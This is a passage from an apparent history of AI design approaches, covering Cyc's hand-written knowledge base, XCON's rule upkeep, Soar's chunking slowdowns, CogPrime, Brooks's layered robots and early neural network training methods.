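genls(Physicist, Person)

The first states that Newton is a physicist, and the second that every physicist is a person. A general rule says that members of a category also belong to any broader category, so Cyc can infer that Newton is a person and apply whatever it has stored about people. This saves a great deal of writing, because the staff didn't need separate rules for cutting up peanut butter, butter and clay if they could put all three in a category of things whose pieces are the same kind of stuff as the whole.

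A statement can be true in one setting and false in another. Dracula is a vampire in Bram Stoker's novel, but vampires don't exist in the real world. Cyc therefore assigned each assertion to a context, which its developers called a microtheory. The assertions within a context are supposed to be consistent, but different contexts can contradict each other. A context can also inherit assertions from another, so a context for the novel could use ordinary facts about people and doors without the assertion that vampires don't exist. This partly answered Dreyfus, because Cyc's contexts shared a common background that SHRDLU's table lacked.

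Cyc still had to find the relevant context and facts. Lenat acknowledged that a search tends to slow down as the number of assertions grows, and he planned to add knowledge about which knowledge to use. Dreyfus objected that the added knowledge only gave the program more to search, whereas people who know more about a situation usually find it easier to recall what matters. Cyc's developers eventually relied on more than a thousand special-purpose reasoning procedures, each fast on a narrow class of problems. These procedures made Cyc more useful, but they also showed that a general logical language and a general reasoner were not enough.

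Hand-written facts could also combine in unexpected ways. The textbook *Deep Learning*, by Ian Goodfellow, Yoshua Bengio and Aaron Courville, retells a story in which Cyc processed a description of a man named Fred shaving with an electric razor. Cyc had a rule that people have no electrical parts, but it treated the razor as part of "FredWhileShaving", so it generated a query about whether Fred was still a person while he was shaving. The rule was reasonable, and its author could hardly have foreseen the problem.

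### What Cyc cost and what it could do

Lenat intended his staff to write only enough knowledge by hand for Cyc to read ordinary text and learn the rest by itself. Accounts of how much work he expected this to take differ. According to Cherniak, Lenat expected to encode the common sense behind a one-volume encyclopedia of 30,000 articles in about 300 programmer-years, spread over a decade. Another account of his forecasts from the same period gives at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years, and probably twice that. In a television programme that Dreyfus describes, Lenat put the chance of success at 60 per cent.

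Cyc had about a million assertions in 1994 and about 24.5 million in 2017. *Obituary for Cyc* (Tsai, 2025) quotes Yuxi Liu's history of the project, which gives a final total of about 30 million assertions, 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars. That is 15,000 assertions per person-year, at about seven dollars each. The effort matched the higher forecast, but Cyc had about 60 times as many assertions as that forecast had rules (although the two aren't quite the same measure). It had still not begun to learn mainly by reading.

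Cyc had passed most of the estimates of how much knowledge a mind would need. Dreyfus attributes figures of 100,000 and ten million facts to Minsky at different times, and Cherniak attributes one million to him. Cyc had ten times as many assertions as the mind Cherniak described had elements, although those elements could be much larger. Minsky and Papert had expected the need for new concepts to taper off. Cyc's growth doesn't show whether it did, because customers also paid for specialised knowledge, but there is no sign that the basic work was ever finished.

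Cyc could nevertheless do some of what Lenat wanted. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc could tell that Isaac Newton is no longer alive, that a dropped apple falls, and that an apple is not bigger than a person. Its clients included the CIA, Goldman Sachs and the Cleveland Clinic, according to Stanford Magazine's *He Taught AI the Facts of Life*.

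Few public tests compared Cyc with other systems. In one of them, Project Halo, three teams, including Lenat's company, encoded about 70 pages of a chemistry textbook in the early 2000s. Their programs then answered exam questions they hadn't seen, about as well as a typical student. The work cost around $10,000 a page. The two teams without Cyc's huge stock of general knowledge did at least as well as Lenat's, so that knowledge gave no obvious advantage in this narrow subject.

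Opinions of Cyc differ sharply. *One Genius’ Lonely Crusade to Teach a Computer Common Sense* (2016) quotes the computer scientist Pedro Domingos calling it "the most notorious failure in the history of AI". Liu also concludes that it failed. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls it a "magnificent experiment" that showed the need for more than logic, though he never managed to use it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, credits Lenat as the first to try really hard to make symbolic AI work.

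These verdicts are partly based on different criteria. Cyc was a working program with paying customers, and Lenat's team kept working on a problem that others avoided. But Lenat's stated goal was a system that could read and learn, and language models achieved that first using a different method.

### XCON and the cost of upkeep

Most of Cyc's knowledge about apples and sleep will stay true, but knowledge about products goes out of date, and keeping it current can take a lot of work. The expert system R1, which the Digital Equipment Corporation called XCON, added any parts missing from a customer's order and worked out how to fit everything into cabinets. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University built the first version with several hundred rules. By 1987 it had about 6,200, and Elliot Soloway, Judith Bachant and Keith Jensen reported that around half of them changed every year, or about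 12 every working day.

New products accounted for much of this, but changes became harder as the program grew. Suppose one rule puts a disk drive in the first free slot, and a developer adds another that treats a new type of drive differently. XCON's programming language generally applied the rule with the more specific conditions, so the new rule could displace the old one in some situations even though nobody had edited the old rule. To make a safe change, a developer had to know which other rules might apply at the same moment.

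A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 1,000 rules make about 500,000 pairs and 6,200 make about 19 million. The actual work didn't grow this fast, because XCON divided its task into subtasks with their own rules, and most pairs never interacted. But developers first had to find out which ones did. Digital's team eventually rewrote the program using a method called RIME, which made explicit how rules competed and in what order they should apply.

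XCON was still a good investment. Its savings paid for the upkeep, and its success encouraged the commercial boom in expert systems. A general store of knowledge would be harder to fund from savings. If just one per cent of Cyc's assertions needed correcting each year, 20 people would have to work full time to make the 300,000 corrections, assuming they worked at the average rate at which the staff wrote new assertions.

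### Hanson and Yudkowsky on content and architecture

In 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the blog *Overcoming Bias* about how machines might surpass people. They disagreed partly over whether AI mainly needed more content (facts, skills and rules of thumb) or a better architecture (the basic design that acquires and uses that content).

Hanson defended Lenat in a post called "I Heart CYC". He accepted Lenat's lesson from Eurisko that architecture is overrated and that AI programs learn slowly mostly because they know so little. He thought researchers kept starting over with new designs when they should have been building a shared stock of knowledge. If content matters most, progress should come from many contributions that spread between projects, and no single team is likely to get far ahead.

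Yudkowsky replied with a version of the renaming test. He argued that if every English name in Cyc were replaced with a meaningless code, Cyc might still have some knowledge of counting and simple logic, but none of people or apples. Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, would play just as well if its names were replaced. The argument is a little unfair to Cyc, because millions of linked assertions limit what a symbol can mean far more than a single link does. But Cyc's symbols were connected to the world only through people who could read them.

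Yudkowsky also pointed to evolution. Chimpanzees and humans have similar brains and separated only a few million years ago, which left little time for evolution to add much detailed knowledge. He inferred that fairly small changes in design had made an enormous difference, and that a similar discovery could put one AI project far ahead of the rest. Hanson thought the important change was that humans could learn from one another, which let each generation build on a growing stock of knowledge.

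Cherniak estimated that the part of human DNA specific to the brain would fill between 10,000 and 30,000 typed pages. His larger estimate of a mind's contents was ten million items, which at up to 60 pages each could fill 600 million pages. If these figures are even roughly right, the design of a brain is tiny compared with what an adult knows, so nearly all of that content has to come from experience. A short design can therefore be enough for a mind that needs that much content, as long as the design can learn.

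### What learning from text changed

Language models acquired from text much of the knowledge that Lenat's staff had tried to write by hand. In 2011, the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense made up of sentence pairs like Winograd's about the councilmen, in which changing a word or two changes what a pronoun refers to. He hoped that statistical patterns in text would not be enough to pass it. By 2019, a language model with extra training on such questions got about 90 per cent right, without a hand-written database of facts.

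Lenat had good reason to doubt that text would be enough, since nobody bothers to write that people have to be awake to eat. But people write many stories in which somebody wakes up and then has breakfast, and a network that learns to predict such stories can learn the pattern even if no sentence states it. Language models also start under the conditions of the renaming test, because each word or piece of a word reaches the network as an arbitrary number. Whatever the model can do with "apple" therefore comes from how people use the word, not from its English label.

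This supports Dreyfus's claim that common sense doesn't have to take the form of explicit rules. He welcomed neural networks in 1992 for this reason, but doubted that their early successes would generalise. His emphasis on the body has held up less well. Lenat had pointed out that a blind woman who couldn't use her hands learned common sense from books read to her. Dreyfus suggested in reply that her bodily skills and imagination might have been necessary. Language models have no bodily skills, yet they explain jokes, gifts and broken tables well enough for everyday use. Text alone can't show whether they could control a body in an unfamiliar kitchen.

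The evidence on Hanson and Yudkowsky's disagreement is mixed. Content has turned out to matter as much as Hanson expected. In 2022, DeepMind trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of its earlier model Gopher, on more than four times as much text. The two models had similar designs and used about the same amount of computing, but Chinchilla did better on most tests. Models from several companies also reached similar abilities at similar times. Developers often train one model on another's output, although Yudkowsky had doubted that AIs with different designs could easily share what they had learned.

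But the content came from a learning procedure, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view than to Lenat's. The core code of a language model is short, and Cyc's assertions played no important part in it. Design mattered too. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI compared the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with an older type. The two predicted words near the start of a passage about equally well, but the transformer did better later on, where it could use more of the preceding text. None of this settles the two men's main disagreement, which was whether a future change in design could suddenly put one project far ahead.

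Learning from text hasn't removed the need for upkeep either. An XCON developer could find the rule about a discontinued disk drive and delete it. A language model's knowledge of the drive is spread over many weights, so developers usually retrain the model or give it current documents to read, which somebody has to maintain. In one of his last papers, written with Marcus, Lenat proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc, whose conclusions people can trace to particular assertions. Stanford Magazine reports that he thought this would make the models more trustworthy and predictable. It is unclear whether that requires a large hand-written store of knowledge, because a language model can also write formal statements and pass them to a program that checks the logic. The program can show that a conclusion follows from the statements, but not that the statements are true.

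Cherniak's verification problem also remains. In a 1986 science fiction piece, he had already made fun of AI engineering that grows more successful while people understand less of how it works. Language model developers mostly rely on testing samples of behaviour, and they still have to decide which situations to include.

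## Getting separate parts to work together

A machine can have the knowledge and methods it needs and still fail because its parts don't work together. Cyc had a thousand or more reasoning procedures, but they all handled statements in one formal language. A general agent would also have to combine vision, movement, planning and several kinds of learning, which have much less in common.

Suppose a robot has to fetch a cup. Its vision system gives a probability of 85 per cent that an object is a cup, but its planner accepts only facts that are true or false. An engineer sets a cut-off at 80 per cent, so the planner treats the object as a cup and loses the information that it might be a vase. Later, the engineers retrain the vision system so that it makes fewer mistakes, but it also assigns lower probabilities and gives the same cup 75 per cent. The planner can no longer find a cup, so the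 robot performs worse even though its vision system has improved.

Mistakes also accumulate. If a task passes through five components that are each right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins it, the robot succeeds about 77 per cent of the time (0.95⁵). With twenty such components, it succeeds only 36 per cent of the time. Real systems can do better, because a robot that looks at its hand after grasping can notice that it missed. But checking takes time, which the components already compete for. A planner that needs two seconds may pass all its tests and still be too slow when a cup is rolling towards the edge of the table.

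In Engadget's *The evolution of cognitive architecture will deliver human-like AI*, Paul Rosenbloom argues that a mind won't simply emerge from its pieces, so researchers have to study the fixed structure that connects them. Soar, which he helped create in the early 1980s, is one such structure.

### How Soar decides and learns

Soar uses a single procedure for nearly all its decisions. As in the General Problem Solver, the basic unit is the operator, but a Soar operator can also be an internal step, such as searching memory. *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (Laird, 2022) describes a cycle that starts when new perceptions and items retrieved from long-term memory enter working memory. Every rule that matches the situation then fires. Some rules propose operators, and others add preferences, such as that one operator is better than another or that Soar should reject a third.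 When no more rules fire, a fixed procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules carry it out by changing working memory or sending a motor command.

In a world of toy blocks, one rule might propose moving any uncovered block that sits on another block onto the table. A second could reject the move if the block is already in its proper place in a tower. Once Soar has selected a move, a third rule sends the command to the robot's arm. Because the rules are separate, a programmer can add a new reason for rejecting a move without rewriting the rule that proposes it.

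Sometimes the rules propose no operator, or several with no way to choose between them, or Soar selects an operator that no rule can carry out. Laird calls this an impasse. Soar responds by creating a substate, a separate workspace linked to the original problem, and running the same cycle there. If a robot could leave a room by either of two doors and has no preference, it can use the substate to simulate going through each one and compare how close it would get to its destination. The comparison produces a preference for one door, which resolves the impasse, so Soar can plan without a separate planning module. If a substate reaches an impasse, it gets a substate of its own.

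Soar can then store the solution as a new rule, a process called chunking. It works backwards from the result through the rules that produced it and collects the facts about the original problem that those rules depended on. These facts become the new rule's conditions, and the result becomes its action. The next time the robot is in a similar position, the rule fires immediately and no impasse occurs. *Chunking in Soar* (Laird, Rosenbloom and Newell, 1985) presented chunking as a general learning mechanism because an impasse can arise over any kind of decision. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (2026) compares Soar's cycle with the versions found in agents built on language models.

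This design avoids some of the fetching robot's problems. Most of Soar's knowledge is in one symbolic format, and a substate doesn't stop the agent from reacting. If Soar is deciding which of several blocks to move and a person takes away all but one, the impasse ends and Soar drops the substate. Laird reports that even with millions of items in long-term memory, Soar can complete a decision cycle within about 50 milliseconds, which is fast enough for real-time behaviour.

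Perception fits less easily into the common format. A symbolic statement that a cup is to the left of a plate omits the exact shapes and distances that determine whether an arm will hit either of them. Soar keeps this information in a separate spatial system, where it can rotate objects and simulate movements. Laird acknowledges a drawback of this arrangement, since Soar needs an interface to pass information between the symbolic and spatial systems. An agent has to create a filter for each property or relation it extracts from the scene, so its rules must already specify what might be relevant.

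### Learned rules that made Soar slower

Chunking should make an agent faster with experience. *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness* (Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom, 1990) tested this on eight small tasks. In every task, learning reduced the number of actions Soar's rules had to perform by a factor of 5 to 14. But in four of the tasks, Soar spent more time matching its rules to the situation than it had before learning.

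| Task | Reduction in actions | Total matching time after learning |
|---|---|---|
| Magic square | 6.6 times fewer | 4 times longer |
| Placing two queens on a small chessboard | 5.2 times fewer | 3.1 times longer |
| Finding a path on a grid | 13.5 times fewer | 1.2 times longer |
| Eight-puzzle (sliding tiles) | 6.5 times fewer | 1 per cent longer |
| Farmer crossing a river | 11.1 times fewer | 5.0 times shorter |
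| Monkey and bananas | 6.2 times fewer | 5.2 times shorter |
| Water jugs | 9.1 times fewer | 5.2 times shorter |
| Syllogisms | 11.6 times fewer | 10.3 times shorter |

In the magic square task, Soar had to fill a three-by-three grid with numbers so that every row, column and diagonal had the same sum. It learned only five rules, but these made each action take about 25 times as much computation.

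The path-finding task shows how this happened. At each grid point, Soar uses its original rules to consider the four neighbouring points, which takes four partial matches (a partial match is one way of fitting the first few conditions of a rule to working memory). After Soar has reached a goal four steps away, it learns a rule that amounts to "if a path of four steps leads from here to the goal, take the first step". To test this rule, Soar's matcher follows every path of up to four steps from the current point, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 partial matches for a single decision. The same kind of rule for a goal eight steps away would need 87,380.

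Chunking and the matcher were both working as designed. When Soar solves a problem deliberately, it can use rules of thumb to try promising steps first and stop when it finds an answer. The matcher has to find every way a rule fits, and Soar's knowledge can't guide or interrupt it. Chunking had moved the search into the matcher, where Soar couldn't control it, so the combinatorial explosion reappeared in what was supposed to be a quick memory lookup.

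Tambe and colleagues considered several ways to reduce the work of matching rules. Putting a rule's conditions in a better order cut this work by between half and three quarters, but finding the best order could take an hour for one rule, and the work could still grow exponentially. A time limit on matching might block a rule that controlled an important device in an emergency. Another option was for Soar to delete rules that took a lot of work to match, but it had no access to its own rules and couldn't compare the work each one took with its benefits. If a fixed program chose which rules to delete, Soar couldn't overrule its mistakes.

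They decided instead to restrict how programmers could describe a problem, by allowing each attribute only one value. Each point on the grid now had separate attributes for its neighbours above, below, left and right, instead of one "connected" attribute with four values. A learned rule then described a particular route, such as up, right, up, right, and needed only four partial matches. Soar had to learn 25 of these rules to cover the same destinations as the earlier single rule, but together they needed just 100 partial matches. For paths of eight steps, the total fell from 87,380 to 648.

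The restriction worked on the other slow tasks too. Without it, Soar had learned 11 rules in the eight-puzzle, and its running time had risen from 29 to 35 seconds. With it, Soar learned 86 narrower rules, and its running time fell from 27 to 9 seconds. However, programmers had to rewrite unordered sets as lists or other structures. Large numbers of rules also slow Soar down, even when each rule takes little computation. On the grid, 142 such rules roughly doubled the time per action. Tambe and colleagues hoped that parallel computers would eventually fix this slowdown.

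Learned rules that slowed Soar down were uncommon. When the study began, the four tasks were the only known cases among several dozen, although three more were found before it was published. But the researchers had made the four tasks smaller, using only two queens in the chessboard task, for example, because Soar could not have finished the full versions after learning. Their measurements therefore understate how much learning could slow Soar down on a larger problem.

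*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* points out that other remedies allowed more varied descriptions but couldn't guarantee that using a learned rule would take less computation than the problem-solving it replaced. Researchers later split chunking into a series of steps, then identified and changed the steps that made learned rules require more computation. With these changes, Soar was consistently faster after learning in the domains they tested.

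Chunking has since improved in other ways. *Procedural Knowledge Learning*, a chapter of Soar's manual, describes an arithmetic agent that learned 1,263 rules under an older version and needs only 8 under the new one, because each rule covers many more cases. Laird reports that the gains in tests far outweighed the overhead of creating the rules. Still, chunking is off by default, and it can conflict with Soar's other forms of memory and learning. For example, a robot might recall that the stapler is in room 12 and learn a rule for going straight there. If somebody moves the stapler, the robot can correct its memory, but the old rule may still send it to room 12. Soar also can't store a general rule from a choice made at random or by reinforcement learning, since it might choose differently next time.

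### TacAir-Soar and the knowledge behind it

Soar's parts could work together well enough for demanding practical use. TacAir-Soar, in development since 1992, simulated military pilots in training exercises. Jones, Laird and colleagues (1999), in *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation*, report that it pursued complex goals in real time, kept track of its situation, coordinated with people and other simulated forces, and accepted new orders in flight. In a 1997 exercise called Synthetic Theater of War, it flew all the US fixed-wing aircraft for 48 hours without a break. The Navy and the Air Force each had it installed at one site.

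This is much stronger evidence than a success with puzzles. The exercise lasted two days, other participants could do unexpected things, and the pilots had to make decisions while the situation changed. But most of what they knew about flying missions came from more than 5,000 rules, which the developers wrote based on what human pilots had told them about tactics and procedures. Soar's decision cycle could be used for any subject, but rules about intercepting an enemy aircraft would be of little help to an agent that had to cook or repair a car. The simulator also supplied information such as radar contacts as data, so the pilots didn't have to recognise aircraft in camera images.

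Learning wasn't an easy substitute for writing rules. An attendee's report on the *30th Soar workshop* describes attempts to use reinforcement learning for realistically difficult tasks such as the video game Infinite Mario. The attendee had the impression that a good graduate student could spend a year adjusting such an agent and still get worse results than with hand-written rules. Language models may now reduce the labour. *NL2GenSym* (2025) describes using them to write Soar's rules from ordinary language, though somebody still has to test whether the rules work together.

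### CogPrime's case for many learning methods

Soar's designers tried to keep integration manageable by using a small number of mechanisms. Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers behind the merged diagram of 2012, instead combined many learning methods in a design called CogPrime, which depends on their interaction. *Engineering General Intelligence*, a 900-page work from 2014 by Goertzel, Cassio Pennachin and Nil Geisweiller, describes the design. OpenCog, the open-source software meant to implement CogPrime, began in 2008 and followed two earlier systems, Webmind and the Novamente Cognition Engine.

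CogPrime's central idea is "cognitive synergy", which Goertzel (2021) defines in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* as different learning processes sharing intermediate results and helping one another when they get stuck. He thinks a system with limited computing power needs this to become very intelligent. For instance, a component that evolves small programs might have thousands of candidates and no way to tell which to develop further. A logical reasoner could narrow them down using the system's knowledge of similar problems. If the reasoner had too many possible inferences to follow, a component that looks for frequent patterns could suggest where to start.

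The components need a common format to exchange this information. OpenCog stored its knowledge in a network of nodes and links called the Atomspace, with numbers attached to show how likely each item was and how much attention it should get. This solves the fetching robot's first problem, since a reasoner that works with probabilities can use an uncertain report. But a shared format doesn't determine when one component should request help from another. The software needs a way to detect that a component is stuck, a way to choose which component to send the request to, a limit on how long to wait and a way to judge the answer. Requests that keep leading to further requests could also cause another combinatorial explosion. CogPrime relied partly on its attention mechanism to prevent this, so that mechanism had to predict which lines of work would be useful, which is itself difficult.

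OpenCog's developers built the Atomspace, a probabilistic reasoner, a program learner called MOSES and an attention mechanism. People used parts of the software to control virtual animals, analyse genetic data and help run the robot Sophia. Goertzel writes that his systems supported some narrow applications, and that the many experiments with general intelligence were meant more to improve understanding than to achieve impressive practical results. These projects showed that the components could run and sometimes work together, but not that they could regularly help when another component got stuck, across a wide range of problems, which was the main reason for expecting CogPrime to become general.

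Around 2020, the developers began redesigning OpenCog as Hyperon. The old Atomspace was hard to spread over many computers, its programming language was awkward, and connecting it to neural networks took a lot of work. Hyperon has a distributed Atomspace and a new language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the same kind of network as the system's knowledge. This lets one component examine and rewrite another's programs. The developers released an alpha version in 2024. In 2026 Hyperon is still a platform for building a general agent rather than the agent itself, and language models have overtaken it.

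### Goertzel's explanation for the slow progress

One of Goertzel's explanations, which he gave in 2021, is that nobody had a theory of general intelligence that could guide a designer as precisely as aerodynamics guides the design of aircraft. Another is that the supporting technology wasn't ready. He pointed out that neural networks produced mostly toy examples for decades, until computers were powerful enough and datasets large enough, and he thought the same advances had created excellent conditions for his own approach. He has also complained about a shortage of funding.

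The comparison with neural networks shows that a long run of weak results doesn't prove an idea is bad, but it gives no reason to expect any particular idea to recover, since many never do. Goertzel also mentioned a growing suspicion that AI based on logic would prove its worth within about five years, as systems combining it with neural networks became more common. This was partly right, since language models now work with formal proof checkers, but they don't need an architecture like CogPrime to do so.

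In writings on CogPrime from the early 2010s, Goertzel argued that if components depend on one another, as synergy implies, a system with most of them in place may perform far worse than the complete one. Simple tests of an unfinished system would then be misleading, and a narrow program built for the test could easily beat it. This is possible, since an aircraft with 90 per cent of its parts may not fly at all. But a design that would never work would also do badly at every stage, so poor results from an unfinished system don't show whether the complete one would work.

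Researchers could run a more informative test without building the complete system. They could give two components problems on which each often gets stuck, then compare their results with and without communication, using the same total computing time. If synergy is as important as CogPrime assumes, the components should solve many more problems when they communicate, and the advantage should grow as the problems get harder.

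### Brooks's different division of intelligence

The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought researchers had trouble fitting the parts together because they had divided intelligence in the wrong places. The usual design had a perception system that built a model of the world, a planner that used the model, and a motor system that carried out the plan. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks argued that specialists working on one part could assume whatever inputs they found convenient. Those building a planner might not discover until much later that no real perception system could supply what it needed.

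In *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"*, Brooks recalls that a 1963 thesis by Larry Roberts showed that a computer could find the edges of wooden blocks in a carefully lit scene. Other researchers took this as evidence that perception was solvable in principle, so they felt justified in giving their programs descriptions of blocks instead of pictures. Simulated blocks then became the main test bed for AI for decades. Brooks suggests that researchers chose problems on which they could make progress because connecting cameras and motors to computers was difficult and expensive, not because they lacked ambition.

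Rodney Brooks proposed dividing a robot's control system by activity. Each layer of his "subsumption architecture" connects sensors to motors and produces a complete behaviour. In his robot Allen, from the mid-1980s, the lowest layer kept the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander around, and a third sent it towards distant places. Engineers could test the lowest layer in a real room before adding another. Higher layers could override some of the signals in lower ones, but if a higher layer failed, the robot would still avoid obstacles.

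Herbert, a later robot from Brooks's laboratory, wandered through offices collecting empty drink cans without a central plan to coordinate its wheels and arm. When the wheels stopped in front of a can, the arm began to reach. The hand closed when an object interrupted a beam of light between its fingers, whether the robot or a person had put the object there. The components coordinated through their effects on the world, so they didn't need a shared description of the can that might be wrong or out of date.

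Layered control works best when the robot can sense whatever matters. It is much less helpful for remembering where somebody left a key yesterday or planning a journey to another city. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh raised this kind of objection in his 1991 paper *Today the Earwig, Tomorrow Man?*, arguing that many human activities depend on concepts and not just on reactions to what is present. Layers can also interfere with each other. An engineer who adds one has to decide which signals it should override and when, and this gets harder with more layers.

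Laird told Engadget that the popularity of this approach had been disastrous for research on general intelligence. Christian Lebiere, who works on ACT-R, explained that perception and movement in physical robots can take so much effort that researchers have little left for work on thinking. But Laird also gave the opposing argument that a theory of thinking without good perception and action lacks a solid foundation. Lebiere said that cognitive architectures had since put perception and action on an equal footing with cognition. Brooks therefore seems to have identified a real weakness, even for researchers who rejected his alternative.

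### What became of Cog

In 1993, Brooks and his colleagues at MIT began building Cog, a robot with a head, arms and torso roughly like a person's. They thought human-like intelligence depended on having a human-like body and interacting with people, and they hoped Cog would acquire abilities somewhat as an infant does. Building Cog was a much larger step than adding another layer to Herbert.

Cog learned to turn its eyes towards moving objects and to reach for things it could see. It could turn a crank and pass a Slinky from hand to hand, using simple oscillating circuits that adjusted to the forces on its arms. In later experiments, it used action to solve a problem of perception, poking objects to find out where they ended and the table began. The work also contributed to Kismet, a robotic head that responded to people with facial expressions.

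These were mostly separate demonstrations by different researchers, and Cog never developed anything like a child's range of abilities. Brooks's group recognised that combining many behaviours into coherent conduct was an unsolved problem. Layers had let the engineers avoid a central planner, but Cog still needed a way to choose between looking at a face, reaching for a toy and continuing what it was doing. The project ended in the early 2000s, and the robot went to the MIT Museum.

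Brooks's ideas had more success in products with modest aims. He co-founded iRobot, which introduced the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002 and sold millions. A Roomba can clean a floor without understanding what a room is for, so its success is weak evidence about general intelligence.

### How the projects stalled

These projects had different goals and fell short in different ways, and one didn't stall at all:

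| Project | Goal | What its developers achieved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soar | Agents with abilities close to a person's | Working agents for many separate tasks | Overtaken by language models in breadth |
| TacAir-Soar | Simulated pilots for military training | Pilots for a large exercise | No stall |
| CogPrime and OpenCog | General intelligence through synergy | Several components and narrow applications | Full design unbuilt; overtaken during the redesign |
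| Brooks's layered robots | Intelligence built up from complete behaviours | Robots that walked, explored and collected cans | Small domains |
| Cog | Human-like intelligence through a human-like body | Separate skills in vision and movement | Small domains; project ended |

Soar is the hardest case to classify, because its developers built it, used it and kept improving it. In 2022, Laird rated it on fifteen abilities he considered important for human-like agents. He rated eight "yes", five "partial" and two "no" (a sense of self and common sense). Even so, after forty years of work, he felt that essential elements were still missing. One of his explanations is that demonstrating an ability in a few agents doesn't show that it is broad enough for a general one. Soar's "partial" for language, for example, rests mainly on agents such as Rosie that handle a restricted form of English.

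Brooks was similarly frank in 2018 about a research community he had helped to start, which studied how perception and action produce animal behaviour. It still couldn't simulate much of the behaviour of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 nerve cells, although biologists had mapped all the connections between them. He also saw no sign of a sudden advance towards general intelligence, but language models soon made that judgement outdated. The worm remains a useful warning for anyone with a diagram of a mind, because its wiring diagram includes every nerve cell but doesn't specify what each connection does.

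## How neural networks were filled in

Biologists mapped every connection in the worm's nervous system without learning what each one does. People who build neural networks avoid this problem by letting training set the strength of each connection. In the 1950s this idea was as broad as any design for a mind, and for decades it worked only on small problems. It then led to the language models that overtook most of the other designs. Neural networks are therefore the strongest counterexample to the hypothesis that designers agree early and stall later, although researchers had to add a great deal to the original idea before it worked on larger problems.

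### What the perceptron could do in 1958

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, called his learning machine the perceptron. The New York Times reported on it in 1958, citing the US Navy, which funded the research. According to The Conversation, the Navy expected the perceptron to lead to machines that would walk, talk, see, write, reproduce and be conscious. The program Rosenblatt demonstrated needed about 50 attempts to learn to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right.

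Unlike most boxes in a cognitive architecture, the perceptron came with an exact learning rule. It multiplies each input x by a weight w, adds up the results, and outputs 1 if the total is above a threshold θ and 0 if it isn't. After each example, it changes every weight:

w ← w + η · (correct output − actual output) · x

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the change. If the machine outputs 0 when the answer is 1, it raises the weights of all the active inputs, so the total will be higher next time. If the output is right, the weights stay the same. Mathematicians soon proved that this rule finds weights that classify every example correctly, if such weights exist.

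For some very simple tasks, no choice of weights and threshold makes a perceptron give the right outputs. Suppose a perceptron has two inputs, with weights w₁ and w₂, and outputs 1 when the total weight of the inputs that are on exceeds a threshold θ. It should output 1 only when exactly one input is on. With both off, the total is 0 and the output must be 0, so θ can't be negative. Either input alone must produce a 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than θ. But then w₁ + w₂ is also greater than θ, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are on. Minsky and Papert analysed limits of this kind in their 1969 book *Perceptrons*.

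A middle layer solves the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are, and the output unit subtracts the second signal from the first. Rosenblatt knew that extra layers would help, but his rule requires a correct answer for every unit it trains. The examples supply one only for the final output, so nobody could work out the correct answers for the middle units.

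### Training through many layers

Backpropagation supplied the missing method. Several people had worked out versions of it before David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986. They replaced the sharp threshold with a smooth curve, so that a small change in any weight makes a small change in the final error E. The chain rule of calculus then gives the effect of each weight on the error, working backwards from the output, and training moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces it:

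w ← w − η · ∂E/∂w

Backpropagation worked for networks with one or two middle layers and usually failed for deeper ones. The chain rule multiplies one factor for each layer, and the sigmoid curve that most researchers used has a slope of at most 1/4. If the weights are around 1, the signal that reaches a layer ten steps back is at most (1/4)¹⁰, or about a millionth, its original size, so the early layers hardly learned. Sepp Hochreiter analysed this problem in 1991, but good remedies took another two decades.

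The remedies included a different activation function, with a slope of 1 for all positive inputs, more careful choices of the initial weights, and shortcuts that carry a signal around a layer unchanged. In 2015, a team at Microsoft found that a 56-layer network without shortcuts made more mistakes than a 20-layer one, even on the images it had trained on. With shortcuts, the team trained a network of 152 layers. Each of these remedies looks like a minor technicality, and none appears in a diagram of the mind.

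### Data and chips

In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues trained a network to read handwritten digits from postcodes. It had about 10,000 weights and learned from 7,291 images. AlexNet, the network that persuaded many researchers to switch to deep learning in 2012, had a broadly similar design but 60 million weights. A network of that size can memorise a few thousand images and then do badly on new ones.

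AlexNet learned from 1.2 million photographs in ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had built by paying online workers to label pictures. AlexNet's developers added shifted, mirrored and recoloured copies of the photographs, because the network memorised too much when trained on the originals alone. The correct label was missing from its five best guesses for 15.3 per cent of the test images, compared with 26.2 per cent for the next best entry in that year's competition.

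Training AlexNet took five or six days on two graphics cards made for video games. A few years earlier, researchers at Stanford had measured speed-ups of up to 70 times from using such cards instead of an ordinary processor. At that ratio, training AlexNet on an ordinary processor would have taken about a year. Researchers might have accepted that for a single attempt, but they had to try many versions to find one that worked, and they would have made very little progress at that pace.

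### Keeping the training stable

An exact update rule can still fail if the steps are slightly too large. For example, if a network has a single weight w and an error of E = 10w², the slope is 20w, so each update multiplies w by 1 − 20η, where η is the learning rate. If η is 0.09, the factor is −0.8, and after 50 updates w is about 70,000 times closer to its ideal value of zero. If η is 0.11, the factor is −1.2, and after 50 updates w is about 9,000 times further away.

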